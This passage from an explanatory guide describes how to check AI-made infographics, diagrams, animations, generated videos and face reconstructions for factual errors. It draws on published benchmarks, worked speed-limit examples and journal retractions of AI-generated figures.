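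Some of the 74 faults do not mislead anyone. Lo and colleagues included charts that only confuse readers, and a missing title was the third most common fault in their collection. A list this long also makes a clean result unlikely. If each fault had an independent 6 percent chance of appearing, 99 percent of infographics would have at least one. The figure of 99 in 100 therefore doesn't show how many of the infographics would mislead readers. To measure that, the auditors would have to separate critical faults from minor ones, as in the list of reference facts for the city's chart.

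The audit's use of an AI annotator is another reason for caution, because *Is this chart lying to me?* found that AI models still have great difficulty detecting misleading charts. But the audit is useful for anyone who gives a generator a topic but no data. They should assume that the numbers are invented until someone has traced each one to a source.

### Keeping the facts out of the painted image

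If image generators have trouble showing facts correctly, other software can draw the facts instead. *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that works this way. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first breaks the request into elements such as claims, numbers, labels and illustrations. The system leaves out any factual element that isn't linked to a passage in the evidence.

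InfoAgent then builds the picture from three layers. An image generator paints the first, which holds the background and illustrations. Ordinary software draws the other two. The second holds the exact text, numbers and charts as editable shapes, and the third holds the arrows, callouts and labels that connect parts of the picture. For the city's infographic, the generator might paint a street scene, while software draws the five bars from the city's table. A checker can then read the bars' values from the file, as with any code-drawn chart.

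InfoAgent checks each requirement and records the result as pass, fail or unknown. For example, if a label should point to the speed-limit sign in the painted street but the software can't locate the sign with confidence, the result is unknown. A yes/no judge would have to guess or call it a failure. InfoAgent does not certify an infographic while any critical requirement is unknown.

When a requirement fails, the system tries to repair only the affected elements and then rechecks everything that depends on them. It rejects any repair that breaks a critical requirement the infographic had already met. In a test on 120 infographics, these repairs changed 12 percent of the picture on average, while regenerating the picture changed 67 percent. Regeneration introduced new errors in 10 percent of the infographics, compared with 3.3 percent for the repairs.

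InfoAgent passed 93 percent of the questions on IGENBENCH and got 59 percent of the infographics fully right, compared with 88 and 45 percent without repairs. The comparison with Nano Banana Pro, which scored 90 and 49 percent, is weaker because Li and colleagues copied those scores from the original paper. When they reran another generator, Qwen-Image, it passed 43 percent of the questions, compared with the 36 percent Tang and colleagues had reported. InfoAgent's 3-point lead over Nano Banana Pro in questions passed could therefore come from a difference in how the two teams ran the test. The gain from repairs is more reliable because both versions of InfoAgent went through the same procedure.

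Li and colleagues also built their own benchmark, in which each request comes with source documents and the system has to select the right facts. Only 28.5 percent of InfoAgent's 200 infographics passed the full checklist, less than half its score on IGENBENCH, but the drop per requirement was much smaller. InfoAgent met 83.5 percent of the individual requirements. Requests had an average of 8.4 requirements each, so if errors were independent, about 22 percent of the infographics would be fully correct. Many of the failures were minor, since 61.5 percent of the infographics met every critical requirement for facts, exact text and the links between labels and objects.

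The benchmark may not strictly test whether generators use evidence. Qwen-Image received the requests without the documents and still passed the full checklist 17.5 percent of the time. Either many of the requirements did not depend on the documents, or the generator already knew the answers.

InfoAgent seems to do worse when the evidence is messy. On a subset of 80 requests, it passed the full checklist 30 percent of the time with prepared documents, 25 percent when it had to find its own, and 20 percent when some sources conflicted. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

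InfoAgent certified 115 of the 200 infographics, but a separate evaluation found critical errors in 9 of those 115. InfoAgent also withheld certification from 17 infographics that had no critical errors. A tester could use the certificate to decide which infographics to examine first, but would still need to check the certified ones.

### Newer generators

The ten generators in IGENBENCH's published results date from 2024 and 2025. Google and OpenAI have since released Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5. These newer models' results on other tasks do not show that the problem has gone away.

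On *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), a benchmark of difficult image requests, Nano Banana Pro received a strict score of 23.9, compared with 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5 and 12.4 for Nano Banana 2, so newer generators aren't always better. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), which tested science illustrations, GPT-Image-2 followed instructions somewhat better than Nano Banana Pro but was less precise.

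Correcting a chart is also still difficult. *PaintBench* (2026) had image models make exact edits to simple plots. NB-2 and GPT-I2 (presumably Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2) scored 38.9 and 34.8 out of 100 on bar charts, and 4.2 and 6.8 on scatter plots, where a model has to keep many small points in place.

People's preferences can't safely replace these tests. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 led the Arena rankings, which are based on people's choices between pictures, by more than 240 points. Among the seven generators that Tang and colleagues compared, its predecessor GPT-Image-1.5 had also ranked first on a preference leaderboard, but it came third on their questions about infographics.

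The generator is often only one part of the product people use. In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote each prompt first. Some of the errors therefore came from working out what to draw rather than from drawing it. A tester should test the product the official will use, and record the generator's version and whether another model rewrote the prompt.

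## Checking diagrams of structures and processes

A diagram often has no axis and few numbers, so a tester has to write down its claims and compare them with the reference facts instead of measuring it. In the official's diagram of how a lower speed limit could prevent deaths, every box and every arrow is a claim. Layout can also carry meaning, since a box inside another box usually stands for a part of a whole, and boxes in a row usually stand for steps in time.

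### Turning a text into a graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of nodes with links between them. Suppose the reference text reads: "A lower speed limit slows traffic. Slower traffic means shorter stopping distances and weaker impacts, and each of these leads to fewer deaths." The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Write a node for each thing or event in the text. Here there are five.
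2. Draw an arrow for each link in the text and label it with the kind of link. Here there are five arrows, all labeled "causes". Other diagrams need labels such as "contains" or "comes before".
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the text do the same for the picture.
4. Pair up the nodes that mean the same thing, then compare the arrows between them.

Suppose the AI system's diagram leaves out the box for weaker impacts and reverses one arrow:

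| Arrow in the text | In the picture |
|---|---|
| Lower limit → slower traffic | Correct |
| Slower traffic → shorter stopping distances | Reversed |
| Slower traffic → weaker impacts | Missing |
| Shorter stopping distances → fewer deaths | Correct |
| Weaker impacts → fewer deaths | Missing |

As with values read from a chart, precision is the share of the picture's contents that the text supports, and recall is the share of the text's contents that the picture shows. The edit distance is the smallest number of additions and deletions needed to turn one graph into the other.

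- Nodes: precision 4 ÷ 4 = 1, recall 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8
- Arrows: precision 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, recall 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4
- Edit distance: 5 (add the missing box and its two arrows, delete the reversed arrow, and add it again the right way round)

Dividing the edit distance of 5 by the ten nodes and arrows in the reference diagram gives 0.5. Some testers count a reversed arrow as one edit instead of two, which would make the distance 4, so a report should state which rule it uses.

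These numbers don't show how serious each error is. The edit distance would be 2 if the diagram had only the reversed arrow, and 3 if it had only the missing box. But the reversed arrow is a false claim (that shorter stopping distances slow the traffic), and it breaks the only remaining route from the lower limit to fewer deaths. With only the box missing, the diagram would be incomplete, but everything in it would be true. The tester therefore needs to mark some arrows as critical, as in the list of facts for the chart.

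### Reading the arrows

The file for a code-drawn diagram contains every label, but it may store an arrow only as a line between two points. *DiagramEval* (Liang and You, 2025) therefore used a model to look at the picture and decide which boxes each line connects. Two researchers checked one extracted arrow per diagram and found that 86 percent of those from published diagrams and 90 percent of those from AI-made diagrams were in the diagram. This check could not reveal arrows the model had missed.

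A model that reads a diagram may also report what it expects to see. In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) tested this with diagrams of how the parts of a program relate. They reversed arrows so that, for example, a diagram showed mammals as a kind of elephant. Average accuracy across ten models fell from 74 to 46 percent, because models often answered from general knowledge instead of following the arrow. GPT-5.4 scored about 91 percent on diagrams with two boxes, whether or not the arrow was reversed, but 86 percent on diagrams with three boxes and every arrow reversed.

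This is a problem for a checker because the model may silently correct the error it is supposed to find. In another version of the test, Cheng and colleagues replaced the names with initials to keep prior knowledge from influencing the models' answers. A tester can likewise cover the labels with codes before asking a model to list the arrows.

Models also read crowded diagrams less accurately. In *Knossos and Ariadne* (2026), GPT-5.6's F1 score for arrows, which combines precision and recall, was 94 percent on simple diagrams and 77 percent on difficult ones. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) found that, in a set of hard cases, models did worst on arrows that overlap or don't point to the right. A person should resolve any disagreement about an arrow.

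### Why similarity scores miss a reversed arrow

CLIPScore, a common measure of whether a picture matches a text, does not require extracting a graph. A model converts the picture and the text each into a list of numbers that summarizes its general content, and the score measures how close the two lists are. A reversed arrow, like a wrong digit in an infographic, changes only a few pixels, so the picture's summary and the score are likely to stay nearly the same.

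In an extreme example from Liang and You, an AI-made diagram contained every phrase in the description but had no clear flow between them. Its CLIPScore was a perfect 1, but its score for connections was 0. Another diagram had all the right connections but a different layout and icons from the original, and its CLIPScore was only 0.26. They also found that deleting every connection from a diagram lowers its CLIPScore, but that switching the layout from vertical to horizontal can recover part of the loss.

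Two researchers then judged whether 50 AI-made diagrams expressed the same logic as the originals. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the F1 score for nodes and 0.41 with the F1 score for connections, but only at about 0.1 with CLIPScore. The F1 scores clearly match the researchers' ratings better, but a correlation of 0.4 is too weak to justify passing or failing a single diagram.

### What the benchmarks found

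*MMMG* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs to score image generators on 4,456 prompts, from preschool to PhD level. The prompts are short, such as one asking for an illustration of the structure of a neuron, so the generator has to supply the facts as well as draw them. Each prompt has a reference graph with six kinds of link: defines, entails, causes, contains, requires and comes before. OpenAI's o3 model identifies which nodes and links from the reference graph are clearly visible in the generated picture.

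The final score is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 minus the normalized edit distance between the reference graph and the part of it that o3 found. The second measures visual clarity by counting the separate regions in the picture. It is 1 for up to 70 regions, 0 for 160 or more, and falls linearly in between, so having 115 regions halves the final score.

GPT-4o scored highest of the 21 generators, with 50.2 out of 100, followed by Google's Nano Banana with 45.7. Its average fell from 64.8 on preschool prompts to 38.6 on PhD prompts. Among GPT-4o's low-scoring pictures, 52.5 percent failed mainly because of the links between parts and 47.3 percent because of missing parts. The weaker generators mostly left out parts or produced clutter. All 21 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer generators have replaced the leaders.

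Because o3 checks only for items in the reference graph, an invented box or arrow doesn't lower the score unless it adds clutter. In the speed-limit example, a reversed arrow would count as one missing link, and an extra arrow from "fewer deaths" to "higher house prices" would not count. The references can also be wrong, even though experts checked them. The published neuron graph shows the dendrites containing the cell body, but dendrites are branches that grow out of it, so a correct drawing could lose points.

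*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise*, a June 2026 benchmark of natural-science illustrations, counts details that the generator invents. It contains 1,300 figures from Nature Portfolio journals, each broken down into small items: pictured objects, pieces of text, relations and layout. An item is required if the prompt mentions it and optional if it appears only in the original figure. Anything else the generator adds is unsupported. A relation gets half its credit for being the right kind and half for having the right direction.

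GPT-Image-2 scored 0.81 for the required objects but only 0.57 for the required relations, and Nano Banana Pro scored 0.77 and 0.54. About 14 percent of the relations that GPT-Image-2 drew had no support in the prompt or the original. Text scores were even lower, at 0.39 and 0.33, partly because a label counts only if its wording is exact. A reversed arrow can still get half credit, which is too generous for checking a single diagram because the arrow shows the relation backwards.

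### Looking right and being right

*SciDiagBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested four systems that turn a scientific paper into a diagram. The test set has 110 published diagrams of 11 types, such as timelines, family trees of species or methods, and diagrams of mechanisms. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each AI-made diagram alongside the human original.

The benchmark scores appearance and correctness separately, since judges easily confuse the two. Structure has one score for layout and another for logical accuracy, which covers whether the connections are right. Content has one score for how well the elements look and another for whether they are correct. Wang and colleagues separate the scores because a neat layout is easier to notice than a wrong dependency, so a model asked for a single score may raise it for neatness.

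Each score is the AI-made diagram's points divided by the combined points of that diagram and the original, so 0.5 means the two tied.

| System | Layout | Logical accuracy | Look of elements | Correctness of elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBanana | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.532 | 0.516 |
| Vanilla (a simple two-step system) | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.506 | 0.465 |
| Paper2Figure | 0.488 | 0.409 | 0.492 | 0.399 |
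| AutoFigure | 0.232 | 0.189 | 0.155 | 0.194 |

Three of the four systems did better on appearance than on accuracy in both comparisons. The gap was widest for Paper2Figure, whose scores imply that its elements earned about 97 percent as many points as those in the human diagrams for appearance, but only about two thirds as many for correctness. PaperBanana's gaps, about 0.015, are small enough that they could be noise. AutoFigure was the exception. Its elements scored even lower on appearance than on accuracy, and it often replaced pictures with blocks of text or plain shapes.

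Scores near 0.5 don't establish that these systems draw as well as people. Vanilla averaged 0.496 overall, almost level with the originals, but when three PhD students compared its diagrams with the originals, they preferred the original in 70 of the 105 pairs on which they broadly agreed. (How far to trust such automated judges is a separate problem.)

*Figures as Programs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap when it compared AI-made figures with the ones researchers had drawn for the same papers. On a scale where 50 means parity, Nano Banana Pro scored 50.7 for aesthetics and 25.3 for faithfulness. So, according to the model that judged them, its figures looked about as good as the researchers' own but were usually less accurate.

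A diagram may be wrong even if its graph is correct. *SciIR* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checks scientific laws separately from structure and process. A drawing of a molecule, for example, could show the right atoms in the right order but give one of them an impossible number of bonds. The paper's checklists use questions that each check one detail, and therefore include some to detect invented details, such as bonds that don't exist.

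### Telling simplification from error

Every useful diagram leaves things out. Liu and colleagues score conciseness separately from faithfulness and give credit for summarizing a method well rather than copying it box by box.

Suppose the official's diagram shows only "lower limit → slower traffic → fewer deaths". The second arrow isn't in the reference graph, so arrow precision is 1 ÷ 2, and recall is 1 ÷ 5. But the diagram is true, because the reference graph connects slower traffic to fewer deaths through a step that the diagram skips.

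Liang and You handle this by comparing routes instead of single arrows. For each pair of boxes that appear in both diagrams, they check whether a route of arrows leads from one to the other. The short diagram has three such pairs (limit to traffic, traffic to deaths, and limit to deaths), and all three also hold in the reference, so its precision and recall are both 1. The tester must find the routes in the full reference graph before removing the boxes that the short diagram leaves out. The formula in the paper removes them first, which would cut the route from slower traffic to fewer deaths and count the shortcut as an error, although the method is meant to accept such shortcuts.

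Comparing routes also misses some errors. In a loop such as the water cycle, every stage can reach every other, so reversing all the arrows would leave the score at 1. The comparison would also miss an extra arrow straight from the lower speed limit to fewer deaths, although that arrow suggests that the limit saves lives in some way other than slowing traffic. The tester should therefore use both comparisons, treating a shortcut that fits an existing route as a possible simplification and examining any other mismatch as a possible error.

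To decide the remaining cases, the tester can read each arrow as a sentence. If the sentence is false or the text doesn't support it, the arrow is an error, even if it simplifies the diagram. If every sentence is true, the diagram can still fail by leaving out something required. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* divides items into required, optional and unsupported, which works well here if the tester bases the required items on the diagram's purpose rather than on the prompt alone.

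Conditions and doubts are the easiest details to leave out of a diagram. The official asked how a lower limit *could* prevent deaths, and the city's totals don't show that it did. If the last arrow is labelled "prevented 6 deaths", the diagram presents a possible mechanism as an actual result. Neither a plain arrow marked "causes" nor any of the six kinds of link in *MMMG* can show this difference. The reference graph should record whether each link is established, possible or conditional (for example, on drivers obeying the limit), and the diagram should show this in its labels, line styles or title.

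### Two figures that passed peer review

On February 13, 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review of sperm stem cells with figures made by the image generator Midjourney. Science Integrity Digest's *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis* (2024) describes a rat with four enormous testicles and labels such as "testtomcels". Another figure was supposed to show the JAK-STAT pathway, in which a signal outside a cell activates JAK enzymes, which activate STAT proteins, which switch genes on. That figure also contained made-up words, and ResearchHub's *Frontiers in Cell Developmental Biology Midjourney Edition* traced its links and found JAK connected to JAK connected to JAK, and then to "STA" and "TAT".

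Three days later the journal retracted the article. According to the publisher's *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024), one reviewer had raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for changes, but the authors did not respond and the journal published the article anyway. This contradicts Science Integrity Digest, which had supposed that neither the editor nor the reviewers looked at the figures. Another reviewer said that they had assessed only the scientific merit and that the figure was up to the publisher, according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*.

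A similar case followed on November 19, 2025, when *Scientific Reports* published a paper on diagnosing autism with AI. No Breakthroughs' *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* describes the paper's first figure, which included a parent whose body merged with a slab of concrete, the phrase "Factor Fexcectorn", and the label "AUTISM" pointing at a small ball outside a brain. The journal's editor said that two independent reviewers had supported acceptance after two rounds of review, and attributed the outcome to human error. The journal added a warning nine days after publication, and *WITHDRAWN* (2025), a notice on an earlier version of the paper, records the retraction in December.

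Comparing the labels in each figure with the terms in its article would have exposed both figures. "Factor Fexcectorn", for example, matches nothing. But these cases became famous because the errors were absurd, so we can infer little from them about how many AI-made figures with correct spelling and a wrong arrow are still in print. Errors in newer images can be much smaller. Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science* reports that in April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a study over a manipulated image. One of the researchers had used an AI tool to move a tape measure in the picture, and the tool had changed the numbers on it.

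## Checking animations and explanatory videos

An animation contains the same kinds of claims as a still picture, plus claims about the order and duration of events and the speed at which things move. Viewers may also infer that one event caused another that closely follows it. An animation also has to show something between the moments its maker knows about. A diagram can mark a car's position at two points on a road and leave the rest blank, but an animation has to get the car from one to the other somehow.

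These claims can be false even if the first and last frames are right. Bubble sort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbors. An animation could show the right lists at the start and end but wrongly show each number sliding straight to its final place.

### Checking events and times

The tester can work through a video in four steps:

1. List the events the video has to show, with the time of each and the state of things at that time. If the facts give only the order, list only the order.
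2. Extract the frames at those times, and at least one frame between each pair of events. Compare each frame with the list.
3. Step through the frames just before and after each event. Check that the right thing changes, in the right direction, and that no effect comes before its cause.
4. Write out the narration with its times, and compare each sentence with what is on the screen when the narrator says it.

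Suppose the official wants an animation of a car braking for a child who steps into the road. According to the reference facts, the car is going 12 meters per second (about 43 km/h), the driver takes one second to react, and the car then slows by 6 meters per second every second. It travels 12 meters before the brakes come on, and another 12*t* − 3*t*² meters in the first *t* seconds of braking. It stops after two seconds of braking, which take it 12 meters.

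| Time since the child steps out | Expected state | In the animation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Brake lights come on, car at 12 m | Brake lights come on, car at 12 m | Pass |
| 2 seconds | Car at 21 m and still moving | Car at 18 m and still moving | Error: 3 m short |
| 3 seconds | Car stopped at 24 m | Car stopped at 24 m | Pass |

The checker would record that the car is in the wrong place at 2 seconds, then look for the reason. The animated car drops to half its speed the instant the brake lights come on, keeps that speed for two seconds, then stops instantly. This error is easy to make because a program can specify only where a movement starts and ends and leave the animation library to fill in the positions between.

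It is also a critical error, because a video meant to explain why speed matters would make the impact look much milder than it would be. If the child were standing 14 meters down the road, a real car would hit them at about 11 meters per second, but the animated car would be going only 6. A checker who looked only at the two listed events, the brake lights and the stop, would have found nothing wrong.

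If the animation is code-drawn, the checker can have the program print the car's position in every frame. In a generated video, the checker has to measure the position in pixels, and may not know how many pixels make a meter or whether the clip runs at normal speed. Ratios avoid both problems. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers three quarters of its braking distance in the first half of its braking time, however fast it was going. The animated car covers only half. (The ratio works only if the playback speed is constant and the camera stays still and views the car from the side.)

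The narration can also introduce errors. If the narrator says that the driver "brakes at once" while the car carries on for a second, the checker needs the list to decide whether the words or the picture is wrong. Sometimes both are correct but out of sync, as when the narrator describes a slower car while the faster one is still on the screen.

### Animations that run but show the wrong thing

Many code-drawn explanations of mathematics use Manim, a Python library by Grant Sanderson of the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. A Manim program can run without errors and still produce an animation that departs from the logic it should show. In *ManiBench*, Oli (2026) calls this fault visual-logic drift. The program may leave out an event, show events in the wrong order, time them badly, or jump to a result without the steps that lead to it.

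One of Oli's examples is gradient descent, which improves a model by adjusting its parameters in small steps. An animation might show the model's error curve changing before the parameters do, which reverses cause and effect even if both end up with the right values.

ManiBench consists of 12 problems taken from 3Blue1Brown videos. Of the nine models Oli tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2.5 did best, and each wrote a program that rendered (produced a video) for 8 of the 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 4, and two models managed none. (The paper's title page says February 2025, but several of these models came out later.)

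ManiBench also defines an alignment score, which measures drift. Each required event has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the events that appear at the right time, divided by the total weight of all required events. The definition is sensible, but the software that computed the scores searched the code for keywords instead of analyzing the videos. As a result, Llama-3.1-8B got a perfect alignment score of 1.00, even though only one of its 12 programs rendered.

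These scores can be too high as well as too low, because a program can mention every concept and animate them all wrongly. Oli calls the scores conservative lower bounds but acknowledges that they do not distinguish a correct animation from one that merely has the right keywords. Oli has designed a review by human viewers but has not yet carried it out, so ManiBench defines drift but does not establish how common it is.

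Liang and Liao (2026), in *ManimCode*, measured rendering and quality separately. They trained a small model to write Manim programs, examine eight frames of each video and revise the code. On 500 test requests, 96.6 percent of its programs rendered, compared with 52.6 percent for the untrained model using the same procedure. On another 100 requests, the rates were 97 and 82 percent.

Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged the videos that rendered, on a scale from 1 to 5. ManimCode averaged 2.94 on the first set and 3.44 on the second, up from 2.48 and 3.00 for the untrained model. So nearly every program ran, but the typical video was mediocre. The last stage of training raised the share that rendered from 88.6 to 96.6 percent on the first set and from 92 to 97 percent on the second, while quality hardly changed. (The additional videos may have been on harder subjects, which would have held the average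 down.)

The quality score is not a measure of correctness either, because correctness counts for only one sixth of the total. The score averages five ratings, which also cover completeness and visual clarity. In one case, the model found and fixed a wrong sum in a video's explanatory text, and the judge gave the video 3.00 before and after the correction. The judge also saw only two frames per second, so it could have missed a brief event or failed to notice that two events were in the wrong order.

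A team member compared 98 pairs of videos without knowing which system had made each one. This person agreed with the judge 79 percent of the time, leaving out ties, when the judge's scores differed by at least 0.5, and 29 percent of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.25. Small differences in such scores therefore mean little, though the 29 percent figure comes from only 14 pairs.

TheoremExplainBench, which Ku and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests longer videos that explain 239 theorems. (Its list has 240 entries, but the ideal gas law appears twice.) It scores the narration and the relevance, layout and consistency of the pictures. Liang and Liao used it to test an existing lecture-making system, TheoremExplainAgent. The system completed videos for 53 of the theorems with the untrained model writing the scenes, and for all 239 with ManimCode. The average visual score rose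 from 2.35 to 3.16 out of 5.

A completed video may still lack part of the explanation, because the system skips any scene that fails to render. Liang and Liao also removed the sound before judging and left out the narration scores, since both versions followed the same lecture plan. That was reasonable for comparing two ways of drawing scenes, but the test could not detect a narrator describing one step of a proof while the screen showed another.

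### Comparing a generated video with a real one

In a generated video, no program controls how objects move, such as making a car slow down at a steady rate. One way to test a video generator is to film a real event, give the model the beginning, and compare its ending with the real one. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of toppling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The model receives the first three seconds of an eight-second clip, or only the last frame of that opening, usually with a description of the scene, and generates the remaining five seconds.

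Software then marks the pixels where something moved in each video. One score, called spatial intersection over union, is the number of pixels with movement in both videos divided by the number with movement in either. If a ball sweeps across 1,000 pixels in each video and 600 of these are the same, the score is 600 ÷ 1,400, or 0.43. Three other scores are based on when the movement happened, how much there was in each place, and how closely the pixels matched.

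Real events don't repeat exactly, so Motamed and colleagues filmed every experiment twice. Compared with each other, the two takes had an average spatial score of only 0.68. The researchers therefore scaled the combined score, called Physics-IQ, so that a second real take would get 100. The best of the eight models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, got 29.5.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, later found problems in the test itself. Of its 198 prompts, 69 were unclear, and 59 of the real clips contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They fixed these problems, changed the scoring formula and tested six newer models. Grok Imagine Video did best with 34.8 out of 100, and P-Video did worst with 25.3. Because the formula changed, these scores cannot be compared directly with the earlier 29.5.

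A score can depend more on how and when a tester runs a model than on which model it is. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 15.7 with the original prompts and 26.5 with clearer ones, mainly because it moved the camera less with the clearer prompts. Six months earlier, in October 2025, a single run with the original prompts had scored 40.6 under the same product name. Testers should record the date each video was made as well as the model.

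Comparing a generated video with a single recording can also penalize a correct video. If a dropped ball bounces left in the recording and right in the generated video, both may obey the laws of physics, but the generated video loses points. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Measuring the motion itself

A tester can avoid that problem by checking whether the motion obeys a physical law. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 40 tasks, including collisions, pendulums, reflections and melting ice. Many of its tests use ratios, like the one for the braking car. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed. Software tracks the ball and computes the ratio, without needing a real clip for comparison.

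Results reported in October 2026 cover eight models and 1,280 videos. Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9. Most measurements earn partial credit that shrinks as the error grows, so these averages are not the percentage of videos that were right. In a test of pendulums of different lengths, for example, a 20 percent error in the measured relationship earns half the credit. Up to 15 points come from a separate rating of whether objects persist and move continuously.

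All eight models scored at least 93 on water finding its level in connected vessels, but free fall was much harder, with an average score of 26.6. The distance a ball falls should grow with the square of the time, so the ball should cover only a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time. Every free-fall video passed the continuity check, which is worth 12 to 15 points, so the average for the physics must have been only about 14 to 17 out of 100.

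The measuring software seems accurate on simple material. Gao and colleagues programmed 480 plain animations to obey the laws, and the software gave these animations an average score of 97.5. Generated video is harder to track. In their comparison, the software's rankings of generated videos agreed with a single person's on 52 percent of pairs, but people agreed with one another on only 57 percent.

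### Realistic videos with wrong physics

The evidence doesn't show that realistic videos tend to have correct physics, so a tester can't save time by trusting the ones that look best. In the test by Motamed and colleagues, the original Sora made the most realistic videos but had the lowest physics score, partly because it was penalized for cutting to new camera angles. Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell Sora's videos from real ones only 56 percent of the time. Across all eight models, realism and physics had no significant correlation, but with so few models, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one.

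Jain and Wu (2026), in *RigidBench*, compared videos from eight newer models with computer simulations of falling, bouncing and colliding objects. Models whose frames looked more like the simulation had larger errors in the objects' paths (correlation 0.89). However, this result depends heavily on two versions of Seedance 2.0, which had the most accurate paths and the least similar frames. Among the other six models, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.5, which is weak evidence from so few models. The results still show that a high similarity score does not guarantee accurate motion, just as it does not guarantee correct numbers in an infographic.

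Even for the best model, Seedance 2.0 Fast, the typical path error was about twice the distance the objects should have moved from start to finish, though the software that estimated depth may have caused some of that error. Every model made its largest errors on free fall, even though only one object moves. Jain and Wu suggest that an early mistake in a long fall carries over into all the later frames. The same can happen in any continuous movement, so a checker should look for the first frame that goes wrong.

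Simulated scenes might disadvantage models trained on real footage. *CRONOS* (2026) repeated part of its simulated test with real recordings and got similar results, which suggests the disadvantage is small.

For *Physion-Eval* (2026), Zhang, Jing and colleagues asked 90 people with science or engineering degrees to look for physical errors in videos from five models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast. The models generated the videos from the first frames of real clips that showed a clear physical process. The experts found at least one error in 83.3 percent of the videos from an onlooker's viewpoint and 93.5 percent of those from a first-person viewpoint. Kling 2.5 did best on the onlooker videos, with errors in 73.8 percent. The rates would probably be lower for videos in which little happens.

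Ordinary viewers noticed much less. Zhang and colleagues showed 16 untrained people a mix of real clips and generated ones with clear errors. With onlooker videos, the viewers called the real clips realistic only 25 to 37 percentage points more often than the faulty ones, depending on the model. Perfect judgment would have produced a gap of 100 points. The gap was wider for first-person videos, at 48 to 62 points, but watching a video once is still not a dependable check.

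Atomic questions can help locate errors. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) uses separate questions about a video's objects, actions and physics. Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. In a video of the braking car, then, the car and the child are more likely to be right than the way the car slows down, so a checker with little time should spend it on the motion.

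### What happens between the known moments

A smooth video can match every known moment and still contain made-up details between them. If the car brakes steadily, the laws of motion determine where it was between those moments. But no law determines whether the child looked before stepping out. Unless the animation hides the child's face, it will show the child either looking or not looking, even though nobody knows which happened.

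Sampling more frames doesn't solve this, because the list of facts contains nothing to check the new frames against. A physics test doesn't help either, since the child could look or not look without breaking the laws of physics. Smoothness can make matters worse, because continuous movement doesn't show viewers where the evidence stops and the invention begins.

The same thing can happen with data. An animated bar that shrinks steadily from 50 to 44 as the years go by shows invented values between the city's annual totals, as a smooth curve through them would. A bar that jumped from one total to the next would show only the city's counts.

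The tester should therefore list each gap as an unknown, alongside the events before and after it, and decide in advance how the video must mark it. The video could cut from one known moment to the next, hide the unknown detail, or show two possible versions side by side. If it shows only one version without marking it as a guess, the checker should record an unsupported claim, however natural the movement looks.

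## Checking reconstructions of what was not recorded

An animation of a braking car fills in the gaps between known moments, but a reconstruction may fill in most of the picture. Suppose a shop's camera across the street recorded one of the city's 44 fatal crashes in 2025, and the driver's face is a blur of 16 by 16 pixels. The official asks an AI system to sharpen the face and gets a clear portrait, but the tester has no clear photograph of the driver at that moment to compare it with.

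Many different faces would have left the same blur, because each recorded pixel holds roughly the average of the light that reached it. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A sharper camera might have recorded four smaller pixels there, all at 100, as on smooth skin, or two at 0 and two at 200, as at the edge of an eyebrow. Enlarging the face to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels replaces every recorded pixel with 4,096 new ones, so the recording fixes 256 averages and leaves over a million values to fill in.

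A generative model fills in details that were not recorded with whatever was typical of the pictures it learned from. This works well for features that nearly every face has, such as two eyes, but it can't reveal whether a particular driver had a scar.

Testers can look for invented details in four ways. They can recompute the recording from the reconstruction and compare it with the original (consistency), measure how much repeated reconstructions of the same recording differ (spread), hide some known evidence and see whether the system recovers it (held-out evidence), and check whether a restored face still belongs to the same person (identity).

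### Recomputing the recording

A consistency test has three steps:

1. Work out how the camera turned the scene into the recording, for example by averaging blocks of 64 by 64 fine pixels.
2. Do the same to the reconstruction.
3. Compare the result with the real recording, allowing for the camera's random error.

If shrinking the reconstructed portrait to the size of the blurry original gives a clearly different image, the reconstruction is wrong. A portrait that passes this check may still be wrong, because different images can shrink to the same one. For example, four pixels at 100 average to 100, and so do two at 0 and two at 200.

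A reconstruction can pass the consistency test and still be wrong. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), an older program that enlarges pictures of faces, had the test built in. It searched the faces that the image generator StyleGAN could produce until it found one that shrank to the blurred input. From different starting points, it found visibly different faces that all shrank to the same small picture.

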